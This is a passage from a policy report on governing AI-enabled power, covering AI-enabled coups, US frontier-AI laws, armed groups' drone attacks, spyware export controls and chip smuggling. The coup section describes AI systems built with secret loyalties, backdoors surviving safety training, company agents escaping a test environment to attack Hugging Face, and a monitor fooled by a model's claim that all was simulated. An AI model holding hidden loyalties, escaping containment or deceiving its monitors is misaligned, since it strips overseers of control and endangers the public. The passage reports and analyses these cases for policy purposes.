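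Court-ordered takedowns seem a better starting point. Microsoft has used civil suits since 2010 to take control of criminals' internet infrastructure, and a judge reviews each request before the company acts. Takedowns are slower than hacking back, and they work poorly when the infrastructure is beyond a court's reach. Letters of marque would let companies act against that infrastructure, but without a judge's review.

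### Could a few people in a company seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently advanced AI could let a small group stage a coup without the human helpers it would usually need. The company executive with sole access to a new model, described earlier, is only one version of their concern. They describe three ways such a coup could happen. Heads of government or military commanders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The leaders of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into their systems, which might then pass an army's tests, be installed in its robots and later turn against the government. Or a small group could keep the most capable models for itself and use the models' skill at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design to gather power until a coup was feasible. The last two could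 start inside a private company.

The 2026 break-ins lend some support to the premise that companies internally run models that are stronger and have fewer safeguards than the ones they sell, and that outsiders may learn what those models did only much later. The break-ins did not involve a person trying to take power.

The rest of the argument depends on AI that nobody has yet built. A company that can break into databases would still need armed machines, or the cooperation of people who have them, to control a capital city. Davidson and his co-authors expect military competition to push governments into handing weapons to AI systems. That may happen, but it would take years of purchases that legislators and generals could see. A company also depends on electricity, chips and staff within a state's reach, so the police could arrest its directors long before its models could defend them.

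Competition is another obstacle. Several companies have models of roughly similar strength, so a plot that relied on one company's model would face governments using the others. This protection would weaken if one company's AI sped up its own research so much that its lead grew from months to the equivalent of years. The most important disagreement between people who take the scenario seriously and people who don't is probably whether that can happen.

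The success of a coup would also depend on whether the plotter could trust the agents. OpenAI could not keep its own agents inside a test environment, which suggests controlling thousands of them during a coup would be hard. A failed attempt by a few people with unreliable agents could still do enormous damage.

More government control over AI companies could make things worse, because a president who controlled the strongest models would have the same opportunity. Davidson and his co-authors think heads of state are as likely a source of danger as executives, so they recommend dividing access. Companies would share their best systems with several parties, governments would buy from more than one supplier, and auditors would look for secret loyalties. The audits would be difficult. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave badly in response to a particular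 trigger, and found that standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Monitoring can also fail. According to Anthropic's review of its break-ins, one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the worst incident because the model insisted in its reasoning that everything was a simulation.

The scenario seems unlikely in the next few years, but most of the recommended precautions are worth taking anyway. For example, an army should not depend on one AI supplier, even a loyal one.

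### What the new American rules require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the most powerful models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risks of using models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers. In the secret-loyalty scenario, the employee protections may be the most useful part, because a colleague is more likely than a regulator to notice the problem.

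SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, however. The definition covers loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and apparently caused far less damage. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty to report it, unless the agents' conduct counted as deception. This probably helps explain why Bonta turned to older, broader laws.

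New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, which neither of the other states requires, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

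At the federal level, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks them would face embarrassment and perhaps lose government goodwill.

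| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Power it touches |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Holding intrusion capabilities |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Holding intrusion capabilities |
| Illinois's audit law | Audits start in 2028 | Holding intrusion capabilities |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with first deadlines this month | Holding intrusion capabilities |
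| Federal supply-chain laws | In force, with litigation continuing | Withdrawing or limiting a service, when the customer is the government |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | In force | Hacking for the state, which it bans without legal authority |

The supply-chain laws let the government punish a supplier whose limits it dislikes, but they don't protect people harmed when a supplier stays silent or leaves without notice. No rule in the table requires a company in Microsoft's position to find out what a military customer is doing, or to explain why it cuts one off.

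Audits could do the most to check what companies hold, provided that auditors can publish what they find. When METR assessed in November 2026 how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the terms let the company remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that the information could help competitors, which is a reasonable concern, but a state regulator with a duty of confidentiality could read the full version without passing it to them.

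## Can armed groups and criminals be kept from AI-enabled weapons?

Armed groups and criminals have no licence or contract to lose, so governments have to deny them weapons, catch them, or stop the weapons in flight. Most of the armed drones these groups use today are ordinary commercial models that a person steers. AI guidance would make several existing controls less effective.

### Which groups the laws of war bind

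An organised armed group in an armed conflict must obey the laws of war, even if it has never signed a treaty. Article 3 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions binds every party to an internal conflict and forbids the murder of people who take no part in the fighting. Customary law also forbids attacks on civilians. A commander who deliberately sends an explosive drone into a village commits a war crime, whether or not a pilot controls the drone.

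Some members of armed groups are prosecuted. In 2024 the International Criminal Court convicted Al Hassan, who had worked for the Islamist police in Timbuktu, and published a warrant for Iyad Ag Ghaly, the leader of JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in Mali and Burkina Faso. The crimes in both cases dated from 2012 and 2013, and Ag Ghaly was still at large.

The laws of war give rebels little reason to follow them. They do not protect rebels from prosecution for taking up arms, so a fighter who spares civilians can still go to prison for rebellion. Colombia's 2016 peace agreement offered a better incentive, an amnesty for rebellion that did not cover war crimes. The FARC dissidents who now attack with drones rejected that agreement.

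Violence involving many gangs never reaches the threshold for an armed conflict, so they fall under criminal law. *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America* (Amaya, 2026) describes a police raid on the Comando Vermelho gang in Rio de Janeiro in October 2025, during which a drone dropped a bomb aimed at the security forces. The United States designated six Mexican cartels as terrorist organisations in 2025, which makes knowingly supplying them a serious crime under American law but does not make them parties to an armed conflict.

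A lone attacker cannot be a party to a conflict, but criminal law can reach such people before they act if the police hear about them. In November 2024 the FBI arrested a man in Tennessee whom prosecutors accused of planning to fly an explosive drone into an electricity substation. He had allegedly discussed the plan with undercover agents.

### Who attacks with drones

ACLED, a non-profit that records political violence, says that 469 armed groups used drones in attacks at least once in the five years to 2025. According to ACLED figures that Amaya cites, Latin America has had about 670 armed-drone incidents since 2018, more than 72% of them since the start of 2025.

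Mexican groups mostly use small commercial drones to drop explosives on civilians, community defence forces and rivals. Attacks on police and soldiers are less common but seem to be increasing, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026), which summarises research by NCITE, a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. Only 27 of the attacks NCITE recorded between 2021 and 2025 were lethal, killing 77 people in total. NCITE could not identify the group responsible for 136 attacks. Semanario ZETA's *Más de mil ataques con drones en México* (2026) counts far more attacks, based partly on defence ministry records, but wrongly describes all of NCITE's incidents as lethal. Mexico's defence minister said in October 2026 that attacks had fallen but gave no figures, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Defensa reconoce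 amenaza nacional por ataques con drones* (2026).

Armed groups in Colombia seem to want control of routes for drug trafficking and illegal mining more than a military victory, according to *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026), a paper by UNMAS, the UN's mine-clearance service. Drones reached 12 municipalities in 2024 and 41 in 2025 (The Guardian, 2026). The national ombudswoman said that 121 drone attacks killed 21 people and wounded 145 in the first five months of 2026, and that a third of the victims were civilians (B.T., *Guerillaer i Colombia mere end fordobler droneangreb i 2026*, 2026). A drone attack in November killed four soldiers in Tibú, near the Venezuelan border (ABC News, *Colombia races to counter a surge in drone bomb attacks*, 2026).

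In the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, JNIM often combines drones with ground assaults. In Al Jazeera's *Are drones, AI making it harder to fight armed groups*, Rida Lyammouri, a Morocco-based researcher, says the drones carry little explosive and matter more for gathering intelligence. They probably help JNIM watch for fuel trucks trying to break its blockade of Bamako, Mali's capital. In The Guardian's *Côte d’Ivoire wary of jihadist threat in north* (2026), an ACLED analyst says JNIM made fewer than 10 drone strikes in 2024. The Azawad Liberation Front, a separatist group in northern Mali, and ISWAP, an Islamic State affiliate based in Nigeria, also use armed drones.

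| Place or group | Period | Drone attacks | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 2021 to 2025 | 221 | NCITE, in Small Wars Journal |
| Mexico | 2020 to 2026 | More than 1,000 | Defence ministry and independent monitors, in Semanario ZETA |
| Colombia | 2025 | 149, up from 38 in 2024 | ACLED, in The Guardian |
| Colombia, against security forces | 2025 | 333, up from 61 in 2024 | Defence ministry, in UNMAS |
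| Colombia | January to September 2026 | 323, up 95% in a year | Ideas for Peace Foundation, in ABC News |
| JNIM | 2023 to 2025 | 69 | ACLED, in Al Jazeera |
| JNIM | 2025 | Around 80 | ACLED analyst, in The Guardian |
| Azawad Liberation Front | 2024 to 2025 | 28 | ACLED, in Al Jazeera |
| ISWAP | 2024 to early 2026 | 10 | ACLED, in Al Jazeera |

The numbers are rough. Both JNIM attack counts come from ACLED, yet the one covering a single year is higher than the one covering three. Still, the increase in Colombia and the Sahel is too steep for counting differences to explain.

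The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, have far more powerful weapons because Iran supplies them. From late 2023 they attacked more than 100 merchant ships with drones and missiles, and in September 2025 one of their drones wounded about 20 people in the Israeli city of Eilat. ADF, a magazine on African security, reports that two Somali groups, al-Shabaab and the local branch of Islamic State, are working with the Houthis to develop drones, mainly for reconnaissance.

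Some groups that could be expected to use drones hardly do. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that Haiti's gangs were making significant use of them, IntelliNews reports, although Haitian prosecutors have investigated gang members over drones from the Dominican Republic. The Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team's *Use of Unmanned Aircraft Systems by Designated Mexico-based Cartels* (2025) says that American officials knew of no cartel drone attack inside the United States, and that the cartels would probably avoid anything that brought more attention from American police.

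### How much of this is AI

Most of these attacks show little sign of AI. UNMAS describes the drones in Colombia as mainly remotely operated and treats autonomy as a future concern. Long-range Houthi drones usually fly without a remote pilot, but they generally navigate automatically to target coordinates that a person chose before launch, so they are not autonomous weapons.

The main claim about AI comes from the Sahel. Lyammouri told Al Jazeera that offline AI tools can help drones avoid detection and jamming, and that groups use such tools to produce training material, images and press releases. The article describes no attack in which AI guided the drone, so there is better evidence that groups use AI for propaganda and training than for guiding drones. Other analysts expect armed groups to use drone swarms next.

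AI guidance would make defence against drones harder. Jammers stop many drones by cutting the radio link to the pilot, but they would be less useful against a drone that could finish the attack by itself. Police can also look for the pilot, who is often a few kilometres away, and arrest him. An attacker whose drone needs no pilot could have left long before police began searching.

### Tracing parts and controlling supply

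Investigators trace a weapon by recording the serial numbers and other marks on its parts, then asking the manufacturer who bought them. The manufacturer may name a distributor, who names a reseller, and so on until somebody has no record or refuses to answer. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, does this in war zones. In March 2025 it reported that smugglers had tried to send the Houthis parts that could greatly extend their drones' range, and that some of the parts appeared to come from Chinese manufacturers.

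Investigators who trace weapon components are better able to identify middlemen than to stop deliveries. A camera or motor may be sold legally several times before anyone breaks the law, and most of the sellers don't know where it will end up. In the 2010s, Islamic State bought drone equipment partly through apparently ordinary technology businesses run by Siful Sujan, a Bangladeshi who had lived in Wales. Much of the equipment had arrived by the time investigators reconstructed the network.

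According to Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drone Operations & Related Supply Chains* (2026), NCITE argues that detecting and shooting down drones cannot solve the problem because cartels treat them as cheap and replaceable. NCITE instead looks for the points where cartels depend on shops, shippers and technical experts. This is sensible, although groups can reduce some of those dependencies. Colombian police said in November 2026 that they had seized three 3D printers that FARC dissidents used to make drone parts in Pasto. A security consultant told ABC News that armed groups had turned to making drones as legal imports became harder. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Bata and Figueiredo, 2026) describes a similar mix of commercial components, shared knowledge and improvised production in Myanmar.

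Controls on drone imports may raise an armed group's costs without disarming it. A workshop that builds drones still needs electronics it cannot easily make, so tracing those parts remains worthwhile. Export controls on advanced AI chips help less, because a small drone does not need a data-centre chip.

### No-fly software and registration

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, has used software to stop them from taking off near major airports unless the owner obtained permission. In 2017 it also blocked flights over parts of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State was using its drones. In January 2025 it removed the hard limits for most American users. Pilots who approach a restricted area now see a warning, based on official aviation data, that they can dismiss.

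DJI argued that operators are responsible for flying legally, and American law did not require the software limits it removed. Brendan Schulman, its former head of policy, criticised the removal because many pilots know little about airspace rules. His objection is a good one, but it mainly concerns careless pilots. Determined groups could already get around the limits. UNMAS reports that armed groups in Colombia recruit technicians who can bypass factory restrictions. Stopping sales has also had limited effect. DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept using large numbers of its drones, obtained through resellers.

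Registration has the same weakness, since the people most likely to register mean no harm. Colombia had 55 registered drones in 2022 and 7,291 in 2025, while attacks were multiplying. A bill introduced there in July 2025, and still under review that October, would require users to register and drones to broadcast their identity, and would make it a crime to arm one. Such a law could at least help police investigate, because an unregistered drone would be grounds for suspicion and sales records might help trace a crashed drone to its buyer.

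### UN resolutions and the Arms Trade Treaty

Since 2001, UN Security Council Resolution 1373 has required all states to eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists. Resolution 2370, adopted in 2017, explicitly mentions drones and their components. In 2023 the Council's counterterrorism committee added non-binding guidance on drones, the Abu Dhabi principles.

The UN has no general definition of terrorism, so these duties are clearest for groups that the Security Council has listed. JNIM and ISWAP are on its sanctions list, but Mexico's cartels are not, and an American designation does not bind Mexico's other trading partners. JNIM has obtained drones despite being listed. Clear duties also do not stop a government that chooses to break them. The Houthis have been under an embargo since 2015, but UN investigators have repeatedly found weapons of Iranian origin in Yemen, and patrols have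 intercepted only some of the shipments.

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires governments to assess the risks of weapons exports and refuse any that carry an overriding risk of use for terrorism, organised crime or serious violations of the laws of war. They must also take measures against diversion. The treaty covers eight categories of arms, including combat aircraft, missiles and small arms. A consumer camera drone fits none of them, even if the buyer plans to arm it. The treaty is more useful against leaks of military munitions from state stockpiles. Iran and Russia never joined, and the United States signed but has not ratified it.

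### Bans on AI users and models that nobody can recall

AI companies can detect some misuse that customs officers cannot. In January 2025, OpenAI cut off a developer who had connected its model to a motorised rifle mount that moved and fired on spoken commands. The device was not an autonomous weapon, because he gave the orders, but OpenAI's rules still forbid it. That August, Anthropic reported banning a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Claude did much of the technical work and helped decide which data to take.

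Companies that monitor their AI services usually catch misuse only after it has happened, and in one case the criminal had already attacked the victims. A banned person can open another account or move to a competitor. Monitoring also requires companies to examine private conversations, most of them innocent.

Banning a user does little to protect people outside the service unless the company also warns the police. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian user over violent content but decided the case did not meet its threshold for reporting to the police. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The weapons were ordinary guns, and nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack. OpenAI later said it would lower its threshold, which will produce more reports about people who are only angry or writing fiction.

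None of this applies to models that people run on their own computers. Lyammouri named the French company Mistral's freely available models among the tools that armed groups in the Sahel use. Mistral cannot see what people ask the models they run themselves, or take those models back. Image-recognition software raises the same problem. In 2020 the creator of a widely used object-detection program announced that he had stopped his image-recognition research, partly because of its military uses, but copies of the program kept circulating.

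A developer therefore has to decide before release whether to withhold a model. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used one to investigate the OpenAI agents' attack after commercial models had refused to help. Withholding a general model because it might someday be used for drone vision would sacrifice a lot and achieve little while similar models are freely available. The case for withholding is stronger for a model that gives specialised help with weapons.

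### Who may stop a drone

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so anyone who destroys one without authority may be committing a federal crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Jamming its radio link is also generally illegal. In 2018 Congress gave the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security the power to stop drones that pose a threat, but did not give it to state or local police.

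Since December 2025, the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defence law, has allowed state and local police and prison officers to detect, track and disable drones that pose a credible threat, provided they have completed federal training and use approved equipment. The federal government also gave $250 million for counter-drone work to the states hosting the 2026 football World Cup and to the Washington area. The armed forces have their own powers, and in August 2026 the army used a laser to bring down three migrant smugglers' drones on the Texas border, according to El Financiero's *¿Qué sabemos de los drones derribados por Estados Unidos en la frontera* (2026).

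New powers are of little use without equipment that works. Colombia's planned $1.8 billion (estimated) national anti-drone shield had not materialised when President Gustavo Petro left office in 2026, and his successor's government said it was not financially or technically viable. Jammers can also disrupt civilian communications. According to UNMAS, people in many parts of the country have no defence except to recognise the buzzing of a drone and run, and they cannot tell an armed drone from one used only for surveillance.

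The SAFER SKIES Act does not let private owners of stadiums or power stations disable drones. They can watch the sky with cameras or radar and call the police, but equipment that intercepts a drone's signals may break wiretapping laws. Owners have reason to complain, because a drone can reach a building within a minute or two of appearing and the nearest trained officer may be much further away.

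But mistakes are easy to make. In December 2024 the FBI received more than 5,000 reports of drones over New Jersey and nearby states, and judged only about 100 worth following up. In February 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone that turned out to belong to the American border agency, according to members of Congress. A security guard with less training would probably do worse, and a falling drone or a jammed signal can hurt bystanders. Owners might also use the power against a journalist filming a polluted river or a strike. A workable compromise would let certified staff at a few high-risk sites act under police direction, much as Ukraine's company air-defence groups work under the air force, and would require a record of every use.

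## Have export controls kept surveillance and intrusion technology from abusers?

Spyware and phone-interception systems ought to be easier to control than armed groups' drones, because a fairly small number of specialised companies sell them, mostly to governments. Each company's own government can require a licence before it exports anything. Export controls have helped put two European spyware makers out of business and pushed a Canadian company out of dozens of countries. But European Union (EU) governments approve about 96% of the export licence applications they decide on, and they have approved sales to governments that spy on journalists.

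### One licence, step by step

Suppose a company in Munich wants to sell a foreign interior ministry spyware for phones, which needs no AI, and facial recognition software for street cameras.

The company first classifies its products by comparing them with the EU's control list of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The list has over 1,800 entries, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The system that installs and runs the spyware matches an entry, so the company needs a licence to export it, but the facial recognition product doesn't match any.

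The company also has to check whether sanctions forbid the sale. EU sanctions on Iran and Belarus, for example, restrict exports of monitoring equipment. If sanctions don't forbid the sale, the buying ministry signs a statement saying who will use the products and for what, and promising not to pass them on. Export officials compare the statement with what their country's embassies and intelligence services know. But a ministry can truthfully write that it will use spyware against drug traffickers and then also use it against reporters.

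The facial recognition software may still need a licence under an end-use control, which is based on how the buyer will use an item and can cover items that are not on any control list. If the company knows that the ministry wants to identify and jail demonstrators, it has to tell the German licensing office, which decides whether to require a licence.

Officials then approve or refuse. EU law requires them to consider human rights, and an EU common position on arms exports requires governments to refuse when there is a "clear risk" of internal repression. If Germany refuses, it informs the other member states. A government that later receives an application for essentially the same sale must consult Germany first but can still approve it.

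The hardest part of enforcing export controls is checking what happens after delivery. American officials visit foreign buyers to check that equipment is at the location listed in the export documents, and made about 1,500 such checks in 2023. This works reasonably well for locating servers, but an inspector cannot tell from looking at a server whose phones the police have been reading, and the buyer keeps the logs. Short licences at least give officials a regular chance to ask how the equipment is being used.

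### The Wassenaar entries of 2013

The export control entry for spyware comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 governments that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items to control. The group decides by consensus, and each member applies the lists through its own law. Its members include Russia but not China or Israel, although Israel largely follows the lists.

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added two entries on surveillance to its control lists, after reports that European companies had supplied repressive governments in North Africa and elsewhere. Britain proposed the entry on intrusion software, which it defined as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and that either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The entry controlled the systems that create, deliver or communicate with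 such software, and the technology for developing it. It did not control the software itself, since that could have made anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop an exporter.

France proposed the entry on network surveillance. It covers only systems that can do all of the following on a large carrier's network: analyse the content of internet traffic, extract and index it, search it for identifiers such as an email address, and map a person's contacts.

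Security researchers objected most strongly to the control on technology. An exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, usually makes a program run instructions supplied from outside, so it fitted the definition. A researcher in Texas might have needed a licence to privately explain a new exploit to a software maker in Germany so that it could fix the flaw. The rules exempted published information, but responsible researchers keep a flaw private until the maker has repaired it. The US government published a draft rule in May 2015 and received hundreds of comments, most of them critical. That autumn HP pulled out of sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications.

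The United States dropped its draft and renegotiated with the other members. In December 2017 they exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents, and narrowed "communication with" intrusion software to "command and control". The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. It lets companies send most of these tools to most countries without a licence, with tighter limits on some government buyers.

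The researchers were right about the wording, and the correction probably did little harm, because a spyware vendor that sells a command system to a police force cannot claim that the sale is a bug report.

### Article 5 of the EU regulation

Wassenaar lists change slowly, and since 2022 Russia has been able to block additions. The EU's Regulation 2021/821, in force since September 2021, tries to cover surveillance products that no list mentions. Its Article 5 applies to cyber-surveillance items, which the regulation defines as dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" using data from information and telecommunication systems.

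A company needs a licence to export an unlisted item if the authorities have told it that the item is or may be intended for use in connection with internal repression, or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. Without such a warning, the company must notify the authorities only if it is "aware" of an intended use of this kind. The Council of the European Union text of the guidance ties that awareness to the company's own due diligence findings. Suspicion triggers the duty only where a member state has adopted a stricter rule under Article 5(3). These national measures appear in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026).

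The awareness test gives companies a reason not to look closely, because they may lose the sale if they find a problem. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) quotes a leaflet in which Germany's licensing office warns that wilfully looking away may amount to awareness. That is one country's reading, and a prosecutor would still have to show what managers had avoided finding out.

The European Commission published guidance on exporting cyber-surveillance items in October 2024. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, it mainly clarifies when exporters should alert the licensing authority. The guidance names facial and emotion recognition, location trackers and video surveillance as products that may call for vigilance even though they are not on the EU's control list. It accepts that surveillance by visible street cameras can be covert if the people filmed do not know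 what else the authorities do with the recordings. *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5* (Helder, Klaui and colleagues, 2024) lists marketing material that stresses covert uses among the warning signs. The guidance is not binding, as Hughes Hubbard's *EU Commission Publishes New Guidelines on Scope of Catch-All Controls* notes, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

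The words "specially designed" leave out some powerful products. MSAB, a Swedish company, makes tools that get past a phone's passcode and copy its contents, usually after police have seized the phone. Sweden's export authority told Human Rights Watch that tools not specially designed for covert surveillance fall outside the definition. Trade data show that MSAB exported to India every year from 2023, but Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that Indian police had misused its tools.

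### What the licence data show

The European Commission reports that EU governments received 320 applications in 2024 to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations. They issued 293 licences and refused 13, compared with 330 issued and 20 refused in 2023. Of the 2024 applications, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems and only 18 were for intrusion software.

The low refusal rate does not prove that officials approve applications without scrutiny, because companies tend not to apply when they expect a refusal, and some ask informally first. The German government, for instance, told parliament in June 2019 that it had not licensed any intrusion software since licensing began in 2015. Judging the approvals requires knowing which product went to which country, and the Commission does not publish this. Under its January 2024 guidelines, governments are to report products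 and destinations in separate tables, partly to protect exporters' commercial secrets.

Human Rights Watch therefore sent freedom of information requests to all 27 member states. Seven supplied their data, but France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which include some of the largest exporters, did not. Two governments asked the Commission how to answer, then copied its suggested wording almost exactly in their refusals.

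Even these partial data show licences that are hard to defend. Poland licensed exports of interception systems to Rwanda in 2023, although the Rwandan authorities had used Pegasus spyware against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. The Polish ministry said several agencies had examined the case and identified no risk of human rights violations.

Bulgaria licensed Circles to export products that exploit weaknesses in the international telephone network to locate phones and intercept calls. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) lists 15 destinations from 2018 to 2023, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Azerbaijan's record of arresting journalists and activists was public knowledge. The documents do not show whether Circles delivered anything, and they describe wiretapping and phone tracking, with no sign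 of AI. The Bulgarian minister said Bulgaria has "zero tolerance" for abuses, and the Commission replied that member states are solely responsible for licensing decisions.

The European Commission is evaluating the whole EU Dual-Use Regulation, according to its *Report highlights EU's continued efforts* (2026). The public could comment until 15 October 2026, according to the Irish Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *European Commission public consultation on the EU Dual-Use Regulation*. Human Rights Watch wants governments to report the exporter, end user, value, outcome and reasons for every licence application. These reports would let people compare a licence with what the buyer later did.

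### The American tools

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps its own list of controlled items and can refuse an export licence on human rights grounds. Since October 2020 it has considered human rights when reviewing applications for nearly all of these items, including many with no obvious police use.

BIS also runs the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutions and people to whom nobody may supply US-origin items without a licence. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on it. Under the rules set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024), the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a party threatens US national security or foreign policy interests.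 It adds names by majority vote but removes them only unanimously, so any one department can keep a company on the list. Listing does not freeze a company's assets or stop it from selling to Americans.

The effect of a listing depends on how much the company needs American parts. In October 2019 BIS listed Hikvision, the Chinese camera maker, and several Chinese facial recognition companies over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Hikvision's revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan that year to about 92 billion in 2024. It could replace many American components and sell to a large home market, including the Chinese police.

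In July 2024 BIS proposed requiring a licence to export facial recognition systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, and restricting exports to foreign police and security services in certain countries. The proposal left out ordinary uses such as unlocking a phone. The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without making it final, so American companies could still sell much of this software abroad without a licence unless the buyer, the country or some other component triggered one.

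### FinFisher, Hacking Team and Sandvine

FinFisher, a group of companies in Munich, sold police and intelligence services FinSpy, spyware that could locate a phone, record calls and read chats. In the summer of 2017, FinSpy turned up on a Turkish website made to look like the opposition's.

Analysts found that this version dated from after 2015, when exports of such software began to require a licence. The German government had issued none, so the sale looked illegal regardless of how it had taken place. *Illegal Spyware Exports*, by the German civil rights group GFF, describes the criminal complaint that GFF and its partners filed in July 2019. Police searched the companies' offices in October 2020. Prosecutors later seized the company accounts, and FinFisher filed for insolvency in 2022 and stopped doing business.

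DW's *Germany charges executives for selling spyware to Turkey* (2023) reported that four executives were charged in May 2023 with selling spyware to Turkey's intelligence services. According to WorldECR (2023), a trade journal, prosecutors said the group had routed exports on paper through a company in Bulgaria while managers in Munich ran everything. One contract, signed in January 2015, was worth €5.04 million. ECCHR's *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations* says the executives are charged with intentionally breaching the licensing rules, which is much easier to prove than complicity in whatever the Turkish authorities did with the spyware.

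Hacking Team, based in Milan, sold similar spyware. In 2014 the Italian government briefly required the company to get export licences on human rights grounds, but the company lobbied successfully against this. The next year Italy gave it a global licence covering many countries at once. In July 2015 a hacker published about 400 gigabytes of the company's internal files, which showed sales to Sudan, Ethiopia and other governments with poor human rights records. Italy revoked the global licence in March 2016, so the company needed separate approval for each customer outside the EU.

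The leak probably did Hacking Team more damage than the revocation, because it exposed the spyware's code and the company had to tell customers to stop using it. A new owner bought what was left of the company in 2019 and renamed it Memento Labs. In October 2025 the security company Kaspersky linked Memento's spyware to attacks in Russia and Belarus.

*Predatorgate*, by EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, counts the effective shutdown of FinFisher and Hacking Team as a success but says no executives were convicted. In both cases, outsiders produced the crucial evidence. The licensing offices did not find the problem first, even though they had the power to demand information from the companies.

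Sandvine, a Canadian company, sold equipment for deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of passing internet traffic. Internet providers use it to manage congestion, and governments can use it to block websites. It sorts traffic automatically, though none of the complaints against Sandvine depended on AI. In 2023 the Citizen Lab found that a device on an Egyptian network, probably Sandvine's, had redirected a presidential candidate's phone towards spyware.

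The Bureau of Industry and Security put Sandvine on the Entity List in February 2024. It listed the company under six places, from Canada to the United Arab Emirates, which made it harder for Sandvine to buy American parts through a foreign branch. Sandvine hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to recommend reforms and lobby officials, according to the firm's *Sandvine Removed from Commerce Department's Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms*. Sandvine changed its owners and leaders, left 32 countries and promised to leave 24 more. The bureau took it off the list in October 2024, and it now trades as AppLogic Networks.

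The change was fast compared with the seven years between Germany's licence rule and FinFisher's insolvency. But the digital-rights group Access Now objected in *Proceed with caution* (2024) that officials removed Sandvine from the list only about a month after it announced the changes in a press release, when it had yet to carry out many of them. The group proposed a probation period with public reports, and relisting if a company fails to comply. This would be a cheap improvement, since the government would spend almost nothing to maintain the threat of relisting.

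### What smuggled AI chips show about enforcement

American controls on AI chips have received far more political attention and money than controls on spyware. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China, mainly to slow its military use of AI. Although the aim is not to prevent police abuse, these controls show how effectively a government with ample resources can enforce a rule against determined buyers.

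The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is weak. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025.

Prosecutors have had some success. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty in October 2025 over exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Others in the scheme allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people over the diversion of servers through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. They allege that the group set up dummy servers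 to deceive inspectors, which, if true, shows that even on-site inspections can fail.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a budget of about $191 million for all its work in 2025, which Congress raised to about $235 million for 2026. A think tank noted that a single BIS officer had covered all of Southeast Asia, one of the main smuggling routes. EU governments together had 415 full-time staff administering controls on all dual-use items in 2024. They reported 270 infringements and imposed 144 penalties.

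Smugglers were only part of the problem, because the policy itself kept changing.

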